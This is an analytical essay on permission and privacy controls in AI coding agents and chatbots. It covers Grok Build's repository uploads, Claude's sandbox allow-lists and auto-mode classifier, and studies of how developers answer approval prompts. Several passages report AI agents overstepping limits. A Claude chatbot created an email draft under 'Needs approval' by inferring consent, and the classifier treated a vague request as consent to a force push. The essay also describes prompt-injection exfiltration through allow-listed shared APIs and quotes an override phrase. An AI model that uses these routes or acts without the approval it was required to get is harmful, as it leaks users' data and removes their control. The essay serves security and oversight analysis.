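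Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, approved of the default and the allow-list. But he worried about the preset list of common domains, because any of them might offer a way to take data out. He therefore welcomed an option that limits the agent to the kinds of web request normally used to fetch information. This makes uploads harder, though the address in a fetch request can still carry some data.

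### Approved destinations that accept anyone's data

Willison's worry proved justified four months later in a different product. Anthropic's Claude chat service can run code in a sandbox, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, and in 2025 Anthropic let that code use the internet. The default setting was called "Package managers only". TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* described it as limiting Claude to "safe" domains such as GitHub and PyPI, which is how most users would have understood the name.

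The security researcher Johann Rehberger looked up the list and reports in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that the first entry was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to send text and files to Claude. The API isn't a package manager, so the setting's name was wrong even without an attack.

An allow-list checks where data is going, but not who can read it once it arrives. Anthropic's API serves many customers at one address, and each of them can store files there. Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude send a user's private information to an attacker's account. The allow-list permitted the transfer because the traffic went only to Anthropic, and the attacker then collected the file from that account.

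The same reasoning applies to any shared service where strangers can open accounts, including code-hosting sites and online storage. Removing Anthropic's API from the list would have closed one route, but Rehberger suspected that other permitted domains offered similar ones. He proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That would be stronger than a list of domains, but a vendor can do it easily only for its own service. Anthropic can tell which customer an upload to its own service belongs to, but it would have to inspect the traffic to learn the same about an upload to GitHub.

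Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger objected that the fault lay in the default network setting. On 30 October he added that Anthropic had since confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup" for the closure.

Anthropic warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Relying on users to watch is a weak safeguard for a feature meant to work by itself, and a user who had read "Package managers only" would have had little reason to do so. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, network access was on by default on certain plans, so some users had never chosen the setting.

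The change of position didn't quickly lead to a change in the software. On 14 January 2026, Willison reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) that Anthropic's API was also on the default list in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on the user's computer. The security company PromptArmor had used the API to take files out of Cowork in a test with a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. Neither Rehberger nor Willison reports a technical fix, so this route may still be open in both products.

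Other vendors permit similar destinations. The "Balanced" preset for Docker's own sandboxes allows access to AI providers' APIs and code-hosting sites, according to Docker's *Policies*. Docker at least names these categories in its documentation and provides a command that lists the active rules, so users can check what the preset allows.

Anthropic still overstates how well Claude Code's sandbox prevents leaks. When it introduced the sandbox, Anthropic wrote that network isolation lets Claude connect only to approved servers and so "prevents a prompt-injected Claude from leaking sensitive information". That doesn't follow, because an approved server may accept uploads from strangers. In May 2026, Anthropic still promised on its sandbox page that sandboxed commands "Cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers". Further down the same page, it warned that allowing a broad domain such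 as github.com can create a path for leaks, and that code may be able to reach unapproved servers because the proxy relies on the address a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

Anthropic makes users responsible for allowing only domains they trust. Since April 2026, users have been able to block particular addresses within a broader permitted domain, which helps if they know which ones are risky. Organisations that need more can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. A developer who needs no downloads can leave the list of allowed domains empty and refuse any request to add one.

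## Grok Build's privacy switch and the uploads it did not stop

The internet-off settings in Claude Code and Codex limit what the agent's commands can reach. They don't limit the tool itself, which has to send code to the company that runs the model. In July 2026 a researcher reported that Grok Build, a command-line coding agent, was also uploading a copy of the user's whole project. Turning off a setting called "Improve the model" did not stop the upload.

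Grok Build comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It is now part of SpaceX, so some sources call it SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI.

### What the researcher recorded

*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher cereblab, describes tests of version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. The researcher passed the tool's traffic through a program that decrypts and records each request. Grok Build sent data through two channels. One carried the exchange with the model, including the contents of any files the agent had opened, and the other uploaded files to xAI's storage on Google's cloud.

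The best-known figures come from a run at default settings on a 12 GB repository of random data. The model channel carried about 192 KB, while the storage channel carried 5.1 GiB before the researcher stopped recording. xAI's servers accepted every upload. The uploads didn't depend on the model doing any work, since most of them went through after the free account reached its limit and the servers began refusing its requests to the model.

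Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* presents the 192 KB as what the coding task required. The number is not enough to show that, because cereblab did not keep the prompt from that session. The ratio between the channels, about 27,800 to 1, depends mainly on how much random data the researcher put in the repository. The important finding is that gigabytes of files left the machine even though the model could not have read them.

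In a second, more direct test, the researcher planted a file containing a unique phrase in a real project of 47 files and switched "Improve the model" off. The prompt told Grok Build to reply "OK" and open no files. The tool still uploaded the project as a Git bundle, a single file that holds a repository and its history. This upload was only about 152 KB, but cereblab unpacked the recorded copy and found the planted phrase word for word. A similar test on an unrelated project gave the same result.

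The model may well have followed the instruction to leave the files alone. *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an article from The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI software, points out that the recording shows a separate storage channel, not what the model did. In another of cereblab's runs with a similar prompt, the contents of an unread file did not appear in the model channel. A separate part of the program made the upload, so the instruction to the model did not affect the upload.

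Uploading the history exposes more than the current files. If a developer saved a password in the repository in March and deleted it in April, the password is still in the history, and the bundle would include it.

Many developers tell Git to ignore files that contain passwords. According to The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026), an ignored file that nobody had ever committed stayed out of the bundle. That follows from how Git bundles work, but cereblab did not test it and makes no claim about ignored files. Grok Build also packed projects into a different kind of archive, which may have included these files.

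Ignoring a file would not have protected it if the agent opened it. When Grok Build read a file of fake passwords, it sent them to the model unaltered and put them in a second archive for storage. Any cloud coding agent may send the model a file it reads, but xAI chose to keep another copy.

### What other people confirmed

Several people found signs of the same behaviour. A developer called wetlink, commenting on cereblab's report, ran the identical program on another Mac and found 339 queued project uploads in its log. They came from four repositories, and in one session the program treated the user's entire home folder as the repository. Two users told The Stack that their logs also appeared to show uploads of private repositories (*Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*).

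A log of queued uploads is weaker evidence than a recording of traffic, because a queued file may never arrive. The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Hari, a software security specialist. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash*, he reverse-engineered the program and saw it upload a complete project in a session where the agent used no tools.

The evidence for the test with "Improve the model" switched off, the traffic volumes, and the recovery of the planted phrase comes only from cereblab. The researcher published the recordings and the method, which makes these results easier to trust than a claim without evidence. The researcher also withdrew an earlier conclusion that the largest uploads had failed. But xAI soon disabled the uploads on the server side, so nobody can now repeat the test under the original conditions.

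The available tests found no repository bundles uploaded by rival tools. The Hacker News reports that cereblab found none from Claude Code or Codex. Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but it reached its usage limit before finishing a realistic task. The Stochastic Parrot later ran each of the three tools three times and detected no bundle, though it used only one prompt on one machine.

### Sending, storing, training and deleting

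A user may accept some of the things a company does with their code and object to others. For example, a developer fixing one file in a client's billing program may accept that the file must go to the model, but object to xAI keeping a copy or training a future model on it. If xAI has already kept a copy, they may want it erased.

"Improve the model" covered only training. The table shows what controlled each decision before the report and what xAI offered afterwards.

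| Decision | Control before the report | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sending: does the project leave the machine? | A flag on xAI's servers and a setting in a local file | The server flag, which xAI used to stop whole-project uploads |
| Storing: does xAI keep a copy? | Zero data retention for eligible customers; storage on by default for others | Zero data retention, `/privacy`, `/settings` and a consent screen |
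| Training: may xAI use the copy to improve its models? | "Improve the model" | The consent screen, which also covers storing |
| Deleting: does xAI erase earlier copies? | None that xAI had publicised | `/privacy`, according to xAI, and a promise to delete everyone's earlier uploads |

Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. xAI offered this to business teams and to programs that use its models directly, but not to individual Grok Build subscribers. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* explains that zero data retention governs what happens to code after the provider receives it and does not stop the code from being sent.

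In wetlink's tests, a local setting called `disable_codebase_upload` stopped the whole-project upload even when other settings were configured to force it. This complicates the claim in The Hacker News that users had a control for training but none for uploads. But cereblab found no description of the upload in the installation script or quick-start material, and a developer who doesn't know about the upload has no reason to look for a setting that stops it.

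### How xAI responded

On 13 July, version 0.2.93 stopped uploading projects. The Hacker News reports that cereblab tested it six more times and recorded no storage uploads. The program had not changed, but xAI's servers now returned an instruction to disable uploads. The developer Peter Dedene saw the same instruction on his account. Gergely reports in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that the AWS engineer Wes Eklund, who had also been tracking the uploads, saw them stop after a remote setting changed.

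This protected people immediately, without an update. It also left the decision with xAI, which could turn uploads back on in the same way. A separate analysis, cited by The Hacker News, found that the upload code was still in version 0.2.99.

xAI's first public statement directed individual users to `/privacy`, a command typed inside Grok Build. The company said it would turn off retention and delete data already uploaded. The researcher tested the command and found that it "does not change what leaves your machine", as Arize quotes. Arize adds that records of coding sessions were still uploading in full, which is hard to reconcile with the six tests that recorded no storage uploads. The tests may have taken place at different times. Either way, `/privacy` is a control over storing, and the server flag is what stopped the project uploads.

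Musk promised that all user data uploaded "before now" would be "completely and utterly deleted". Axios notes that customers have no clear way to verify this, and that anyone whose repository contained passwords or access keys may still need to replace them. It was also unclear how many people the uploads had affected and whether anyone had looked at the files.

xAI published Grok Build's source code on 15 July. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes its accompanying statement, which acknowledged that retention had been on by default during the early beta for users without zero data retention. The company said it had turned this default off for everyone on 12 July. According to CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement*, xAI had not published an advisory explaining exactly what it had collected or said whether it would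 notify the people affected.

Publishing the code helps people examine newer versions but reveals little about the tested version. Willison found apparently disabled remnants of the upload system but no record of earlier changes to the code. The Stochastic Parrot searched a published version and found no mention of Git bundles or `disable_codebase_upload`.

xAI added an explanation of Grok Build's privacy controls to its documentation on 28 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). In its October version, SpaceXSI's *Security* states that users can turn off retention through `/privacy` or `/settings`. It also describes a screen that asks users to let the company keep data "to improve the product and model".

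Asking for consent before storing data is better than storing it by default. But as xAI describes it, the screen asks about storage and training in a single question, so a developer can't let xAI keep data to investigate faults while refusing to let it train models on that data. The Grok Build section of the page also doesn't explain which files leave the machine. Someone who refuses consent could make the same mistake as someone who turned off "Improve the model", and assume that their files aren't uploaded.

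### Whether an accurate label was enough

xAI can fairly argue that "Improve the model" was literally accurate. The label contains no promise about uploads, and nobody has shown that xAI trained on code from people who had switched it off. SpaceXSI gives the phrase a similarly narrow meaning on grok.com, where the company keeps coding sessions so that users can return to them. There the switch determines whether it may also use those sessions for improvement.

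A reasonable user would know that Grok Build has to send some data to xAI's models to work, and so wouldn't expect the switch to keep all code on the machine.

A user could still reasonably conclude that xAI would not collect files the agent didn't need. If the agent sends the files it needs, and the user has refused to let xAI use their data for improvement, xAI seems to have no reason to collect the rest. Musk later wrote that keeping some data was helpful for debugging, but users who had seen only the switch and the setup instructions had no way to guess that reason.

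The label is therefore a weaker example of overstated protection than Amazon's promise of "complete isolation", which was false as written. xAI's main failure was uploading whole projects without clearly telling users or giving them an obvious way to refuse. A more precise name, such as "Allow training on my data", would have made the switch harder to misread, but users still would not have known about the uploads.

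xAI's later assurances are harder to defend. Musk wrote that "your privacy settings are always respected", and the company's statement of 15 July claimed that when users had disabled data upload, "this choice was respected". The company's claim may be true of the local setting, since wetlink's tests support it. But a developer who had turned off "Improve the model" would probably think both statements applied to them, and in cereblab's test the whole project was uploaded anyway.

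Users can misunderstand switches in other products in a similar way. Cursor's Privacy Mode stops the company from training on a user's code and limits what it stores, but prompts still go to a remote model. According to Arize, Cursor also uploads code in pieces if the user turns on its project search index, then discards the readable text. Arize considers this acceptable because Cursor documents the upload and its purpose, so developers can decide whether to use the index.

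## The "Needs approval" setting that does not always ask

xAI could defend its "Improve the model" switch by pointing out that the label covered only training. "Needs approval", a setting in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, is harder to defend in that way because it names exactly what a user expects to happen. A user who connects Claude to an email account can choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each kind of action. In the early summer of 2026, two researchers at the University of Washington chose "Needs approval" for creating drafts, and Claude created one without asking.

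This test comes from *How Agents Ask for Permission*, in which Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI and reviewed 21 permission systems that other researchers and programmers had proposed.

### The draft that nobody approved

For each product, Michael and Roesner opened a new account in a clean environment, looked through the menus for permission settings and granted a few permissions, giving chatbots access to a test Gmail account and desktop agents access to a local folder. They then gave the agent a task that needed the permission, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated it in a new session under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost it.

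The Claude chatbot recorded its requests to outside tools in the browser's console, a log that anyone can open, so the researchers could see more than the screen showed. The request to create the draft was tagged `approvalRequired: false`, although that action was set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their own request. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Their paper doesn't include a reply from Anthropic.

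Michael and Roesner conclude that a language model was sometimes reviewing actions in the user's place without telling the user. The evidence that the prompt was missing is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The tag shows that the software treated the request as needing no approval, but not why. A fixed rule that exempted drafts could have produced the same tag, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be only a plausible guess.

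In Anthropic's defence, the draft did little harm. The user had asked for an email, nothing left the account, and the user could delete the draft. The draft is also the only example Michael and Roesner give, so their study doesn't show that Claude would send an email without asking.

Someone who chooses "Needs approval" has turned down "Always allow", which lets Claude go ahead by itself. If Claude may treat the original request as approval, the difference between the two settings depends on how Claude reads that request. The only way the researchers found to turn this behaviour off was to withdraw Claude's access to the tool. An accurate label for what they saw would be "Ask me unless Claude thinks I have already agreed", and many users would probably not choose that setting for their email.

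### Taking a permission back

Claude Cowork prompted the user for approval before it used a folder or deleted anything in it, but Michael and Roesner found no way in the app to revoke a permission once they had granted it.

Suppose a user lets Cowork delete files in a folder on Monday. When they start a new task on Tuesday, Cowork has to ask for permission again. But if they reopen Monday's session on Friday, that session can still delete files in the folder. Michael and Roesner say this contradicts the warning Cowork shows when it asks for permission to delete. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were to uninstall the app or to use the operating system's own controls, where these exist.

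A user who grants a permission for one task would reasonably expect it to end with that task. Cowork met that expectation for new sessions but not for old ones, which are easy to forget.

The researchers tested two modes of ChatGPT, which handled approval in opposite ways. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval every time it took an action that a permission covered, and the researchers couldn't turn the prompts off or approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a browser on a remote computer, they found no permissions to set, and ChatGPT opened Gmail and took other actions without the approval that chat mode required. Agent mode doesn't promise to ask first, but someone used to chat mode's prompts could easily expect it to.

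Codex was the clearest of the five about automatic review, in which a model decides on actions in the user's place. It had a separate setting for this, which was off by default and which users could turn off again at any time. The setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't choose automatic review for routine tests and still get prompts for network actions.

| Product | What happened in the tests | What the user could not do |
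|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Usually asked, but created a draft unasked under "Needs approval" | Turn off the automatic decision and keep the tool |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders | Revoke access that an earlier session had received |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action a permission covered | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acted without asking | Set any permissions for the remote browser |
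| Codex | Asked, unless the user had turned on automatic review | Turn on automatic review for some tools only |

ChatGPT's chat mode also had an automatic check, but this one blocked actions instead of letting them run without approval. When the researchers asked it to send an email containing "Ignore all previous instructions", a phrase typical of attacks, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. A check that only adds refusals may annoy users, but it doesn't weaken a promise to ask them first.

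### How much the tests can show about coding tools

Of the five products, only Codex is mainly a tool for developers. Cowork is a general agent for files on a user's computer, and the rest are two chatbots and the browser mode of one of them.

The chatbots are still a fair comparison for how coding tools word their controls. The same two companies make Claude Code and Codex, and the Claude chatbot sent its email request through the Model Context Protocol, which coding agents also use. A user who sees "Needs approval" in a chatbot has the same reason to expect to be asked as a developer who sees it in a terminal. The comparison is weaker for consequences, because an unwanted draft is much easier to undo than an unwanted shell command.

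The chatbot's behaviour also does not show how Claude Code behaves. For Claude Code, Anthropic's November 2026 documentation describes a stricter rule for connectors, which link Claude to services such as Gmail. If an organisation has set a connector's tool to ask for approval, and that setting reaches the Claude Code session, the user gets a prompt even when another rule would allow the action.

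The tests have other limits. All five products are closed software, so Michael and Roesner could observe their behavior but couldn't inspect their code. They granted only a few permissions in each product. They reproduced the surprising results but didn't run enough trials to estimate how often Claude acts without asking for approval. They used Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, which newer models have since replaced, and the vendors may have changed the settings too.

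*Sandbox shell command runs with network permission without asking*, a report on Cursor's user forum, describes a similar failure in a coding tool. A user of version 2.4.36, from February 2026, had set network access to "Ask Every Time", but Cursor sometimes ran commands with network access without asking. One was a `brew install`, which downloads and installs software. A forum reply called this "a real bug" and agreed that the setting should always prompt.

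The user had changed a related setting mid-conversation, and the reply suggested that Cursor might not have applied the change properly. This is one person's report with no steps to reproduce it, and the thread closed without mention of a fix. It is still a useful contrast, because the reply agreed that the setting should ask every time.

### What researchers have proposed instead

The 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review date from 2024 to 2026, and all but one are described in research papers. All are designed to fit an agent's permissions to the individual user, although five do not let the user set those permissions directly.

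Twelve systems try to save the user effort, some by letting people write their rules in ordinary language and others by predicting what a user would allow. Eleven express the rules in a precise formal language. Twelve enforce them deterministically, meaning that the same request under the same rule always gets the same answer, or that the user decides. No system fully achieves all three aims.

Deterministic enforcement would help most with a setting like "Needs approval". Ordinary program code could check the setting and show a prompt, without a model deciding whether the user had already agreed. Users would see more prompts, so systems that rely on deterministic enforcement often try other ways to reduce the number of decisions.

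The commercial products did better than the 21 proposals at letting users change or revoke a permission later, despite Cowork's problem with old sessions. Only six of the proposals clearly allow this, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from a user's answers but give the user no way to stop the learning or undo it.

### What Claude Code tells users about auto mode

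In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules and the classifier model decide most of the permission requests that users would decide in Manual mode. Michael and Roesner distinguish auto mode from the chatbot's behaviour because users can turn auto mode on or off. Anthropic presents the mode as a response to approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". The mode began as an opt-in preview and became the usual default within eight months.

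| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview for the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Planned default in most other Claude apps on those plans |
| By 12 November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

The last date comes from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which lists the default on only three plans as of 26 August. Anthropic ties the wider default to version 2.1.283 and applies it to sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Headless runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health data law.

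Claude Code shows terminal users one notice about the new default, at the top of the first session it affects. In VS Code, the notice stays until the user dismisses it. People who had already chosen another mode in their settings keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. The status bar shows "auto mode on" while the mode is active, so a developer who missed the notice can still find out.

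Anthropic explains in its documentation that the classifier "reviews actions instead of you and blocks the ones it judges unsafe". This wording is accurate, and it makes clear that users will not be asked to approve actions and that the result depends on a judgement.

Anthropic was less careful in October, when it announced the change for its other apps. It wrote that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked", which implies that the check never makes a mistake. It would have been accurate to write that the check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. The announcement will also reach many people who have never read a technical manual.

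### What Anthropic claims for the classifier

Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. One comparison covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

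This is encouraging but doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would make its percentage look better.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could take over an agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it provides very little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

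Automatic review made a clearer difference in Codex, where the same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of the review after the test, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

The most useful results for judging the classifier come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In 52 real cases where Claude had tried to go further than an employee wanted, the classifier missed 17%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few dangerous cases, the 17% is a rough estimate, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Sonnet 4.6 to a newer one. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode and also found that it misses some risky actions.

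Anthropic reports that in most of the failures it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and Claude tried a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user had said nothing about overwriting history, but the classifier treated the request as consent.

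The Claude chatbot gave a similar reason for its unapproved draft. Anthropic's rules for auto mode are meant to prevent this by requiring a user who wants to lift a block to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. Anthropic says it tried to correct the remaining errors by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

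The classifier does fail closed in one important case, when Anthropic's servers are reviewing the actions and return no verdict. Claude Code then refuses the action instead of running it unreviewed.

### Whether "approved" needs a person

If the only aim is to stop harmful commands, it may not matter whether a person approves each command. A classifier that catches more harmful commands than a tired developer gives better protection. Anthropic makes roughly this argument, and it is a strong one for routine work. Anthropic also admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

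But approval also records that a particular person accepted an action. Suppose a company requires an engineer to approve every release of its billing program. If a release goes wrong, the manager will want to know who looked at it and what they knew. An engineer might have known that the finance team was closing its accounts that day and asked for a delay. The classifier works from the conversation and the agent's actions, so the closing wouldn't affect its decision unless someone had typed it.

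Vendors rely on this second meaning too. When Wiz reported that Claude Code's edit dialog named the wrong file, Anthropic answered that the user had approved the edit. It couldn't give that answer about an edit in auto mode, where the user may have seen no dialog. At most, the user accepted auto mode in advance, and someone who started in it by default may only have seen a notice.

Under Anthropic's own rules, a model's approval cannot always replace a person's. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and from approving its own pull requests. When a tool requires the user's direct consent, auto mode bypasses the classifier and prompts the user.

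The word "approved" should therefore be kept for decisions made by a person. "Allowed by automatic review" would accurately describe the classifier's decisions, and "Approved by you" the user's. Michael and Roesner similarly argue that permission systems must make clear when and how they use language models to make decisions. Changing the labels would take the vendor very little work and add no prompts.

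Developers who want a person to decide on particular actions can stay in auto mode and add a rule that always triggers an approval prompt. Anthropic calls this a "human checkpoint" and suggests it for pushes and pull requests. These rules match the text of a command, so they have the same weakness as a rule that forbids `git push`. Before releasing the billing program, the company could also require a person's approval on the server that holds the shared code. Claude Code's permission mode doesn't affect that server's rules.

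## How developers answer permission prompts

A rule that requires a person's approval helps only if that person reads the prompt and can tell from it what will happen. People may accept a harmful action because of approval fatigue, which is the usual explanation, because the prompt left out important information, or because they believed a sandbox would catch any mistake. Studies from 2026 offer useful evidence about fatigue and missing information, but very little about such beliefs.

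### 290 reports of agents mishandling files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 come from GitHub issue trackers. Claude Code accounts for 97 and Codex for 61. Confirmed harm occurred in 158 cases, and the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness not yet shown to cause harm.

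The researchers looked for causes in the model, in the tool around it and in the user's review of its requests, and a report could have more than one. The tool was a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168 and user review in 105. Of those 105, the researchers coded 80 as automatically approved, a category that includes users who had turned on a mode that skips prompts. They coded 31 as uninformative approval, in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. At least six reports fall into both groups.

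Their example of an uninformative prompt is `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script called `setup.py`. Many Python projects have a script with that name, so the request looks routine. But the prompt shows only the script's name, and approving it allows whatever the script contains. If someone had added a line that deletes the developer's photographs, the prompt would look the same. To find that line, the developer would have to open the script, and any other files it calls, before answering.

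When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex displayed a dense one-line script to check whether the file existed, change it and then search it. The user could also choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, the editing command in the script. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in the products they reviewed show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format.

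The 80 automatically approved cases are weak evidence of how people answer prompts, because many of these users had turned prompts off. Zhong and colleagues argue that users do this because the alternative is to answer hundreds in a session. They also report that repeated requests to rerun a command outside the sandbox push people to disable the sandbox. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for them is user complaints. Few people file a report when automatic approval works well or when a prompt stops a mistake, so 105 out of 290 isn't the share of all harm that better review would prevent. The researchers also built a file system meant to show users what commands do, which gives them an interest in blaming a lack of information.

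### What practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Eight of the 115 said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about prompts. Their answers overlap because someone can skim most requests and still check the file name.

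| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They check the named file | 31.8% |
| They focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They take more care over writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges | 76.6% |
| They take more care when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |

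Most respondents save their attention for requests that look risky or out of place. That is a sensible way to handle many prompts, but it works only if the risk is visible in the prompt. `python3 setup.py` doesn't look destructive, and it wouldn't seem out of place in a Python project. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the dialog named the wrong file, so checking the named file would not have protected anyone.

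One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or time pressure rather than a preference. If a developer approved thirty uploads to a shared repository in the week before a release, a tool that learned from those answers might stop requesting approval for uploads, although the developer never decided that it should.

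The figures are self-reported, and the researchers think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher. They recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and just over half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. They also didn't ask survey respondents which tool they used, so the results can't show whether developers pay more attention to one product's prompts than another's.

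Developers who pay little attention to prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent as it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users also interrupt more often.

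Interrupting can stop an agent that has misunderstood the task, but it can't take back a password that has already left the machine. Watching the agent also gets harder as runs get longer. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

Developers who review code carefully may not be as careful when they approve an AI tool's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that researchers have mostly studied the two practices separately, so little is known about whether the same developers do both well. The paper surveys developers about both to find out.

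### Rules that people write in advance

If people answer prompts badly when they are busy, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States in August 2026. None of them worked in software, so the results apply to developers only indirectly.

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. The assigned tasks required 11. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach because they went beyond what the user had requested. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

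Yan compared three designs for handling 18 actions, seven of which were cases of overreach. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants wrote rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

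| Result | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but they also blocked less overreach, by 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-screened design, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The small saving in time could have been due to chance.

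Required actions went ahead at a high rate in all three groups, including 94.1% among people asked to approve each action and 96.9% with model screening. So the groups that blocked more overreach weren't refusing everything.

The rules gave little protection mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until a prompt appears, and people often said yes then. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Some participants had said before the task that the assistant should never take certain actions. They later received prompts about those actions in 56 cases and approved them in 24.

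Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved more often. The participants most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain the lower overall protection, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

The setting was artificial, with no real money or private data at risk. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the original sample gave a similar result. Overreach isn't always harmful, either. Of the 109 people who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight, 98 approved it, and many may have thought it was a good idea.

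Participants in all three groups reported high control, but the groups differed considerably in how much overreach they blocked. A developer who selects "ask" in a coding tool could feel similarly well protected, even though the protection depends on how they answer the prompts.

### What vendors' approval rates measure

Vendors can see how people answer prompts in real work, but they publish few details. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article gave a figure of 93%. Neither article gives the period covered, the number of users or the method, so the difference may not mean that people became less careful.

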